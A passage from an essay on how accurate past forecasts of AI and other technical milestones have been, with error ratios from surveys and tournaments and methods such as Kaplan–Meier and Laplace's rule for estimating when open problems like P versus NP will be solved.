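The gap between answers was even larger when respondents were asked about jobs instead of tasks. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Some of them may have thought the two questions were about different things, but it is hard to see why automating a job would take about seventy years longer than automating all the tasks in it. Differences of a few years between these surveys therefore mean little.

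### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey included 32 tasks meant to make its forecasts testable, and Levermore (2023) scored them as of February 2023. The respondents' forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower is better. The survey scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. It would have scored 0.27 if respondents had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long, so their dates were not much too early or too late overall.

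Respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.216, hardly worse than the survey. Levermore's method was harsh because it rounded probabilities down. A task with a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten counted as 10%, even five and a half years after the survey. Six of the 24 tasks scored at 10% had happened. Progress was faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. For example, respondents gave a median of three years for AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, and it had still not happened.

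What counted as a success also depended on the surveys' definition of "feasible", which was that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. A laboratory might have been able to build a system that played Angry Birds well but chosen not to. Levermore could count only public results, but allowed for the extra year by checking in early 2023 what respondents had expected to be feasible by about the end of 2021.

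Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for mathematics. In 2016 their median forecast was that AI would take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human had scored 90. This was about nine and a half years after the forecast, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 0.28.

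### A Millennium Prize problem

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes a lot of work and money but no new ideas, and "insight". They thought people were quite good at predicting grind. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They asked how anyone would begin to estimate when it would be proved, which mathematicians seldom tried to do.

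The 2023 survey asked AI researchers how long it would take for an AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The median answer was 27 years, or 2050. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. This was 2.9 years after the survey, so the error ratio is 0.11.

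The ratio depends on how the forecast's wording is read. If the method was within reach a year before anyone used it, the task was already feasible in September 2025, and the ratio falls to 0.07. The list also allowed easier problems than the Millennium ones, which could move the date earlier still. But *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from September 2026, reports a dispute over whether OpenAI had drawn on a mathematician's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that it had. A strict judge might therefore say that the AI had human input and that the forecast is still open. Even if an undisputed solution took until the end of 2028, the ratio would be only 0.19.

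A single ratio of 0.11 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance of a solution within 2.9 years. The survey had 39 tasks, so even perfectly calibrated respondents should expect two or three to be solved this early relative to their medians, and anyone looking for a striking error will find one. The Putnam forecast, from a different survey, missed in the same direction, and the forecasting tournaments also had their worst results in mathematics, which together are better evidence of bias.

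### Tournaments and panels

Survey respondents had no particular reason to think hard about their answers, but tournament organisers reward accuracy and often recruit people with a record of good forecasts.

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of several AI benchmarks on the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. On 30 June 2022 Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. Progress that the forecasters had expected to take nearly four years had taken under one, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 0.24.

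The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included superforecasters and experts in the subjects of the questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

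The participants also underestimated scores on three benchmarks: MATH, a general knowledge test called MMLU, and a reading test called QuALITY. Across all four AI outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. These are bad results, but the four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would probably have made all of them.

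The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group did better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The participants did not underestimate all technology, since they were too optimistic about green technology. For instance, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

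A survey by the website AI Digest was much more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The table's starting scores include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while AI Digest was preparing the survey. The last column divides the expected rise in score by the actual rise. This gives a rough error ratio that assumes scores rose at a steady pace.

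| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Rough error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
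| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These forecasters came mostly from the site's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, the group overshot only on SWE-bench, and those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Having recent scores and forecasting only one year ahead helped them. They did worse when they had less to extrapolate from, predicting that three AI companies would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

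*AI 2027*, one of the best-known scenarios of fast AI progress, also got SWE-bench wrong. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts regularly since June 2025. In an early round, experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and it happened the following year. One such result doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, but several of the panel's other forecasts have been too slow as well:

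- **Hard programming problems.** The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that results published soon after the survey suggest this was a substantial underestimate.
- **Longer software tasks.** In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from a starting point of 1.5. Before the survey had even closed, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

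Longer-running records look less dramatic. Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 about dates or quantities. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* reports that the community beat naive baselines on both, though this was Metaculus's assessment of its own site. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives no probabilities, so we can't tell whether 33 hits is a good result. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gave probabilities for his 2017 forecasts and got a Brier score of 0.22. He says in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) that he did best where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

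### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest recent case of the older kind of mistake. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took eight years instead of five, a ratio of 1.6. If the end point is a car that can drive anywhere a competent person can, it had not been reached by late 2026, and the ratio had already passed 2.8.

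Other companies did worse. In 2016 Ford said it intended to have large numbers of fully autonomous cars carrying passengers by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up on the company developing the system. Elon Musk said in late 2015 that Tesla was about two years away from complete autonomy, and made similar promises for years. All these forecasters had products to sell and investors to impress, so they may not have believed the dates they gave.

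AI researchers with less at stake were more cautious. In the 2016 survey, their median forecast for when machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person was 2027. That date has not passed, but respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates.

Self-driving cars were hard partly because they have to be much more reliable than a program for solving Olympiad problems, which is impressive even if it solves only one in three. A car that handles 99% of journeys safely is still dangerous. Developers also can't anticipate every unusual situation on the road, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

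### The ratios so far

The table lists the AI forecasts from this and earlier sections that are clear enough to score. It leaves out the Fifth Generation project, Simon's predictions about music and psychology, and any forecast made as a joke.

| Made in | Forecast | Time predicted | Time taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Dostert: machine translation | 5 years | over 12 | over 2.4 |
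| 1957 | Simon and Newell: chess champion | 10 years | 39.5 | nearly 4 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: important theorem | 10 years | 39 to 69 | 3.9 to 7 |
| 1962 | Good: machines for the hardest science | 16 years | about 64 | about 4 |
| 1966 | Papert: recognising simple objects | 55 days | 3.6 years | 24 |
| 1967 | Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 25 to 30 years | longer | over 1 |
| 1970s | Levy: chess program of International Master strength | not before 2000 | until 1988 | 0.6 or less |
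| 1986 | Levy: chess champion, from the trend | 8 or 11 years | 11 | 1.4 or 1.0 |
| 1990 | Adams: chess champion | 4 years | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| about 1994 | Levy: beating the best at Go | 41 years | 22 | 0.5 |
| 1997 | Hut: the same | 100 years or more | 18.7 | 0.19 or less |
| 2007 | Hsu: the same | 10 years | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| 2012 | Brin: self-driving cars for the public | 5 years | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | Coulom: beating the best at Go | 10 years | 1.8 | 0.18 |
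| 2016 | Researchers: Angry Birds | 3 years | over 5.5 | over 1.8 |
| 2016 | Researchers: Putnam competition | 33.8 years | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| 2018 | AlQuraishi: protein structure | 4 years | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | Hypermind: about 50% on MATH | 3.8 years | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | Tournament: Olympiad gold | beyond 2025 | 3 | below 1 |
| 2023 | Researchers: long-unsolved mathematics problem | 27 years | 2.9 | 0.11 |
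| 2025 | AI Digest: five benchmarks | 1 year | varied | 0.6 to 1.8 |

### Did the errors change direction?

The table seems to show that forecasts used to be too short and are now too long. Six of the eight made before 1990 were clearly too short, and six of the eight made since 2014 were too long. The change came at different times in different areas, since forecasts about Go were already too long in the 1990s and Brin's 2012 forecast about cars was too short. It is unclear how much of this pattern is real.

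Some of this comes from when we score the forecasts. A forecast of 27 years made in 2023 can't prove too short until 2050, and we can score it before then only if the problem is solved early. Long forecasts from recent years can therefore enter the table only with low ratios, and the ones that will prove too short are not in it yet. Forecasts from the 1960s have had plenty of time to prove too short.

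Fame adds to the effect, because few people quote a forecast that was about right. People remember Simon because he was so optimistic, and they quote the forecasts about Go and mathematics because those were so pessimistic.

The kind of forecaster has changed too. Simon, Papert and Brin predicted the success of their own field or project, as in the planning fallacy. Most of the recent forecasts that overestimated how long a problem would take came from surveys, tournaments or people watching someone else's work. The 1972 poll of computer scientists is the closest early equivalent to a modern survey, and its answers about human-level AI were no more optimistic than modern ones.

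To avoid the first two problems, we can score every question in a survey, including those still open. Levermore did this and found ten successes by early 2023, where respondents had expected about nine, so the forecasts showed almost no bias over that period. Later respondents did not think the 2016 answers had been too pessimistic either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys in the final version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), and for 15 of them the expected date had moved later since 2016.

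Another way is to use only short forecasts, which have had time to prove either too fast or too slow. These do favour a change. Forecasters on Hypermind, in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks described above, and the AI Digest forecasters were slightly too slow on average. Most of these errors were much smaller than the error for the Millennium problem, where the ratio was 0.11.

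The most likely explanation is that forecasts for mathematics, text and code have tended to be too long since about 2021, while forecasts for robots and vehicles have not. That would fit both Levermore's results and the history of self-driving cars. If so, no single correction will work for every AI problem, and it would be a mistake to multiply a new forecast by 0.2 because the Putnam and MATH forecasts were much too long. Scoring all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey again would be a better test than adding another famous case to the table. Respondents expected 20 of those tasks to be feasible within ten years, and the ten years ended in June 2026.

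## Computing a base rate from solved and unsolved problems

A forecaster with a clear end point but no trend to extrapolate can still ask how long similar problems have taken. Many of those problems are still open, and leaving them out makes the median time too short, as with the unfinished textbooks.

### Five invented problems

Suppose a field has posed five problems. Researchers solved A after 4 years, B after 10 and D after 20. C has been open for 15 years and E for 40. If we count only the solved problems, the median time is 10 years and the maximum is 20, but that maximum can't be right because E has already been open for twice as long.

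The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, counts each open problem for as long as it has been observed. It produces a survival curve, which shows the share of problems still unsolved at each age. At each age when a problem was solved, we multiply the curve's previous value by the share of the remaining problems that stayed unsolved past that age.

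| Age | Problems in the calculation | What happens | Share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | A, B, C, D, E | A solved | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 years | B, C, D, E | B solved | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 15 years | C, D, E | C leaves, still open | 60% |
| 20 years | D, E | D solved | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 40 years | E | E leaves, still open | 30% |

Problem C leaves the calculation at 15 years because it is only 15 years old, and we don't know whether it will still be unsolved at 20. Up to year 15, it counts as a problem that could have been solved but wasn't. The curve first falls below 50% at 20 years, so the median is 20 years instead of 10, and we expect 30% of such problems to stay unsolved for longer than that.

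If the solution rate is constant, we can estimate it more simply by dividing the number of solutions by the total number of years that all the problems have spent open. Here that is 3/89, or 3.4% a year. The half-life is 0.693 divided by the rate, which gives about 21 years. Without C and E, the rate would be 3/34 and the half-life about 8 years.

Both calculations assume that the problems still open are no harder or easier than other problems were at the same age. They also assume that the list is complete. If people had posed a sixth problem and forgotten about it, no statistical method could correct for the omission.

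### How long famous conjectures last

Mathematical conjectures are a convenient reference class because they are stated precisely and usually have a known date. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for AI Impacts, describes a Kaplan–Meier survival curve for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which AI Impacts collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. A constant solution rate with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely.

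Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia. They found exact dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open. They estimated the solution rate by simulation rather than with Kaplan–Meier. They simulated conjectures being posed at a rate growing by 2% a year, as on the real list, and gave each one a random time to solution. They adjusted the solution rate until the simulated conjectures had roughly the same ages, and the same ratio of solved to open, as the real ones. The best-fitting constant rate was 0.01 a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years.

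If the rate is constant, the chance of a solution within t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t). Bergal's half-life gives a rate of 0.0059 a year and a ten-year chance of about 6%. Hisano and Sornette's rate gives a ten-year chance of about 10%. At these rates, we would expect mathematicians to settle one or two of twenty famous conjectures in a decade.

Both lists came from the same website, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Bergal warns that a conjecture may be famous because it was hard, which would make the list overstate how long conjectures take to solve. But people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make the list understate that time. Few of the conjectures stayed open for several centuries, so the far end of the curve is especially uncertain.

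Hisano and Sornette found evidence that their data was missing cases. Old conjectures were more common in it than they should have been, given how fast the number of conjectures was growing. Many conjectures solved within a few years or decades probably never became well known enough to make the list. Removing conjectures less than 20 years old improved the fit, but a rate estimated that way applies to problems that have already stayed open that long.

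The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously. If more people solve problems faster, a rate averaged over centuries is too low for today. Hisano and Sornette used world population as a proxy for the number of mathematicians, but acknowledged that it probably understates the growth. They concluded that there was too little data, and too much change over time, for a meaningful estimate. They kept the rate of 0.01 because they could not reject it, and three curves that were more complicated fitted about as well.

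*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they had taken. This seems to show that growth made no difference, but the study left out unsolved problems, as did the calculation without C and E. It could also miss a real acceleration. If mathematicians suddenly began solving every kind of open problem twice as fast, they would solve twice as many each year, but at first those problems would be just as old as before.

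A 6–10% chance of being solved within ten years is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a famous conjecture, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate is also based on a period when people did nearly all the work. Later, in 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that Gasarch had not expected to see settled in his lifetime (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026).

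### P versus NP by 2024

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. Stephen Cook stated the problem in its modern form in 1971.

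In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* a roughly 50% chance of a solution by 2024, based on how long 18 mathematical problems had taken. All 18 had been solved, as a reader soon pointed out, so the estimate had the bias that Kaplan–Meier is meant to remove. Hisano and Sornette's larger list included open problems and gave 41%. They thought this showed that the first estimate was optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

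The 41% figure contains a different mistake. Hisano and Sornette say that they combined their rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but they do not show the calculation. A constant rate of 0.01 over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024 gives the same figure, 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%. That would have been a sensible forecast in 1971. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the forecast should have counted only the chance of a solution in the remaining 12.

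The difference is like that between a newborn's chance of dying before 53 and a 41-year-old's chance of dying before 53. If the rate is constant, only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 matter, and the chance is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. The result hardly depends on that assumption, since the lognormal, a skewed curve that Hisano and Sornette also fitted, gives 12% for a problem that is already 41 years old.

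Nobody had solved P versus NP by 2024. This favors a forecast of 11% over one of 41% or 50%, but a single outcome is weak evidence. The stronger reason to prefer 11% is that it uses a fact everyone knew in 2012.

### What the specialists expected

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has asked computer scientists three times when somebody would settle whether P equals NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reported 100 replies. The second and third polls appeared in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). People answered each poll about a year before it was published.

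| Poll | Replies | Expected an answer before 2100 | Middle answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 62% | 2030s | about 35 |
| 2012 | 152 | 53% | 2060s to 2080s | about 50 to 75 |
| 2019 | 124 | 68% | 2050s | about 35 |

The median answers are approximate because the counts published for 2012 and 2019 don't quite add up. The medians leave out people who gave no opinion and count "never" as later than any date. In 2002, 21 people gave no date, so the 62% figure understates how optimistic the others were.

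The third poll took place 17 years after the first, and its median answer was later by about the same amount. Seventeen people in the first poll gave a date before 2020, including Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of the field, who said 2012. Another participant recalled saying in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure". Clyde Kruskal, who wanted to "be wrong only once", answered 2036 in 2002 and again in the third poll.

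Fortnow said in the first poll that a solution might come in 5 years or 500, and gave 2050 as a date. In the third, he said the timing follows a Poisson distribution, "so I'll always say 50 years in the future". In a Poisson process the chance per year never changes, so the expected wait is the same however long we have already waited. If 50 years is the half-life, the rate is 1.4% a year, slightly higher than the rate for famous conjectures. If the rate really is constant, it is correct to move the predicted date later every year, even though doing so looks like a failure to learn.

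In 2011, Aaronson refused to predict when P vs. NP would be resolved in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. He agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can make decent probabilistic predictions about an event that depends on new knowledge, and said he didn't know whether the answer would take decades, centuries or millennia. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on the content of a problem. It has less force against a base rate, because we can compute one from how often people have solved past problems without knowing what idea is missing.

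By late 2026 Aaronson and Fortnow disagreed sharply. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", which he had never felt before. AI systems had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture. In 2011 Aaronson had feared that the key ideas for a closely related problem were in textbooks nobody had written yet. The AI systems had also proved a limit on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

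In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP proof the year's most important result in the field so far. Nine days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still expected no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and he sees no good approach to that. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon.

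They disagree about how much the algebraic result shows about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. A base rate from famous conjectures can't settle that, because it is the same for every problem on the list. But it does show how strong Aaronson's argument needs to be. The conjecture record implies a 6–10% chance of a proof in the next ten years, so anyone who thinks a proof by 2036 is more likely than not is relying almost entirely on recent events.

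### Estimating from a problem's age

Often there is no good list of similar problems, and the forecaster knows only how long this one has been open. In the 2012 poll, the complexity theorist Paul Beame noted that P versus NP was 40 years old and would therefore "bet even money" on a solution in the next 40. After n years without a solution, the rule behind this bet gives the following chance of one within the next m years:

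chance = m / (n + m)

With n and m both 40, the chance is 50%. It is 20% for the next ten years.

The formula comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace considered repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, and treated every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This is the success rate we would get by adding one success and one failure to the n observed failures.

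If each year is a trial, a problem that has been open for n years has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of staying open for another year. If it does, its chance of staying open the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Its chance of staying open for m more years is the product of the first m of these fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of a solution within m years is 1 minus this, or m/(n + m + 1).

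*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out that the effect of the extra 1 depends on the unit of time. If a problem has been open for ten years, the chance of a solution in the next ten is 1/3 when a trial lasts a decade, but 10/21, or 48%, when a trial lasts a year. The choice of unit shouldn't change the answer. As the trials get shorter, the extra 1 matters less and the formula approaches m/(n + m), which gives 50% here in any unit.

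A second argument supports the same conclusion. If we come across a problem at a random moment between when it is posed and when it is solved, there is a 50% chance that we are in the second half of that period, with less time left than has already passed. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, shows how easily the assumption of a random moment can fail. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of its publication, when the rule would have predicted a solution within months. People who work on a problem often learn of it when it is new, so they should be especially wary of this argument.

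Gasarch's forecasts for another problem happen to match the rule closely. In 2002, Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) reports that he expected a proof by 2011 when asked in 2006, by 2026 when asked in 2016, and by 2046 when asked at the start of 2026. The rule's medians for forecasts made in 2006, 2016 and 2026 are 2010, 2030 and 2050. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. The error ratio is therefore 4 for the first forecast, about 1 for the second, and below 0.1 for the third if we take the full 20 years. Gasarch scored the third as right "literally but wrong really", since he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

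### Does age matter?

Under the rule, unlike under a constant rate, a problem becomes less likely to be solved in any given year as it gets older. A problem that has been open for n years has about a 1/n chance of being solved in the next year, which is 10% after ten years and 1% after a hundred. Hisano and Sornette's rate is 1% at every age. For P versus NP in 2012, the rule gives a 23% chance of a solution by 2024, twice the chance that the constant rate gives. For problems more than a century old, the rule gives a lower chance than the constant rate.

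A falling rate makes sense if some problems are much harder than others and we can't tell which. Suppose half the problems in a field have a 10% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 30 years, about 96% of the problems still open are hard ones. The average annual solution rate for open problems has dropped from 5% to 0.5%, although no individual problem has become harder.

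The lists of conjectures show little sign that the rate falls with age. A constant rate fits them well up to about a century, possibly because the easy problems never got onto the lists. The constant rate is therefore better supported for a famous problem that has already lasted for decades. For a new problem of unknown difficulty, we should expect the rate to fall with age, but 1/n is far too high a starting rate.

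### Davidson's version

The rule performs worst on new problems. Laplace's original version gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. Tom Davidson points out in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Even before seeing any data on a particular building or project, we know these chances are too high, because buildings seldom collapse and ambitious research seldom succeeds right away.

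Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, replaces the 50% with a more realistic first-year chance, 1/N, taken from reference classes and common sense. In Davidson's usual version, after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within m years is:

chance = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With a larger N, the early years of failure change the estimate much less, because success that early was unlikely anyway. If the first-year chance is 1/100, for example, 50 years of failure lower it only to 1/150. The chance of success within the first N − 1 years is even, so a forecaster can choose N by estimating how many years it would take for such a problem to have an even chance of being solved, then adding one.

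The table compares the chance of a solution within ten years under each method. Davidson's formula uses a first-year chance of 1/100 to match Hisano and Sornette's rate.

| Years already open | Age only, m/(n + m) | Davidson's formula, N = 100 | Constant rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 8% | 10% |
| 50 | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 5% | 3% | 10% |

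Using the second column instead of the first changes the forecast by a factor of more than seven for a problem that has been open for five years, and by a factor of less than two for one that has been open for a century.

A further setting controls how quickly failures change the estimate. Davidson's formula treats the starting guess as one imaginary success among N imaginary trials. If the guess counted as a tenth of a success instead, 50 years of failure would lower an estimate of 1/100 to 1/600, which Davidson considers too large a change. If it counted as ten successes, the same 50 years would lower the estimate only to 1/105, which is appropriate only for someone who was already nearly certain how hard the problem was.

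Davidson estimated the chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2036, counting from a start in 1956. As of 2020, Laplace's rule gave 20%, while Davidson's central first-year chance of 1/300 gave 4%. Davidson then allowed for other starting dates and for versions that count researchers or computing power instead of years, and reached a final estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

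Davidson took the first-year chance from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 if conservative, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technologies that changed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
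| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures had the best data, from AI Impacts, but Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building human-level AI. The class Davidson ranked most informative had weaker data, consisting of eleven scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, so the list has the same bias as *New Scientist*'s 18 problems. Davidson lowered the estimate to correct for this, but without a count of the failures nobody knows how large the correction should be.

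Choosing the classes therefore takes judgment, and Davidson thinks reasonable people could differ from these numbers by a factor of three or more. The starting date is often hard to justify too. Kurt Gödel described something very like P versus NP in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. Counting from then instead of 1971 lowers the age-only chance of a solution in the ten years after 2026 from 15% to 12.5%. The starting date matters less when N is large, because N is then a bigger share of the total.

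The most serious objection to the formula is that it depends only on how much time has passed. It gives the same answer whether researchers are stuck or have doubled their best score since last year. For protein structure prediction, recent contest scores gave a far better forecast than the problem's age. Davidson accepts this objection and presents the result as a starting point that other evidence should change. If there is a good measured trend, the forecast should rely mostly on that.

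### Programmes with and without a method

Davidson's most informative reference class includes both projects where people already knew how to do the work and projects where they first had to find out how. The Human Genome Project, an example of the first kind, and fusion power, an example of the second, show why it helps to separate them.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. Frederick Sanger had published a method for reading DNA in 1977. The project had to make that method cheaper and use it on a huge scale, so its managers could measure how quickly the cost per letter was falling. They declared the sequence complete in April 2003, after 12.5 years, which gives an error ratio of 0.8. Competition from Celera, a private company, helped speed up the project.

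About 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the existing method could not put in order. By 2022, researchers had filled in nearly all of it using newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. If the end point is a gapless sequence, the project took more than 31 years and the ratio is 2.1. The schedule was a good estimate only for the work that already had a method.

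Fusion power had no such method. Physicists in the 1950s understood how fusion releases energy, and had used it in hydrogen bombs, but they didn't know how to keep the fuel hot and stable long enough to run a power station. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. With that as the end point, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 3.4. A stricter end point, a fusion plant selling electricity, had not been reached in 2026.

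Funding explains some of the difference. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor as early as 1990 under the largest budget and none under the smallest. Actual funding later fell below even the smallest budget, so supporters of fusion can say that nobody tested the optimistic dates. But those dates also depended on reactors working roughly as expected, and hot fuel repeatedly leaked energy faster than the designers had hoped.

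The two programmes suggest a way to divide up a forecast, though two cases chosen with hindsight can't supply a base rate. For steps already done on a small scale, a forecaster can use a schedule and add the usual overrun. A step that needs an idea nobody has had yet should get its own base rate. Suppose a programme has five years of routine work that can start only after a discovery, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The median time to the discovery is 35 years, so the median for the whole programme is 40, and doubling the speed of the routine work would shorten that by only two and a half years.

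## Adjusting for more researchers and for AI that does research

These base rates come mostly from conjectures that small numbers of people worked on without AI. A field that is growing quickly, or that can hand part of its work to AI, should solve problems faster. In 2026 the speed-up was perhaps fiftyfold for famous mathematical problems but only about twofold for research on AI.

### Counting effort instead of years

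A rule based on a problem's age counts every year equally, even if ten times as many people worked on the problem last year as in its first year. Effort, measured for example in researcher-years, is a better unit. If we put effort in place of years in Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, the chance of a solution is:

chance = future effort / (past effort + future effort)

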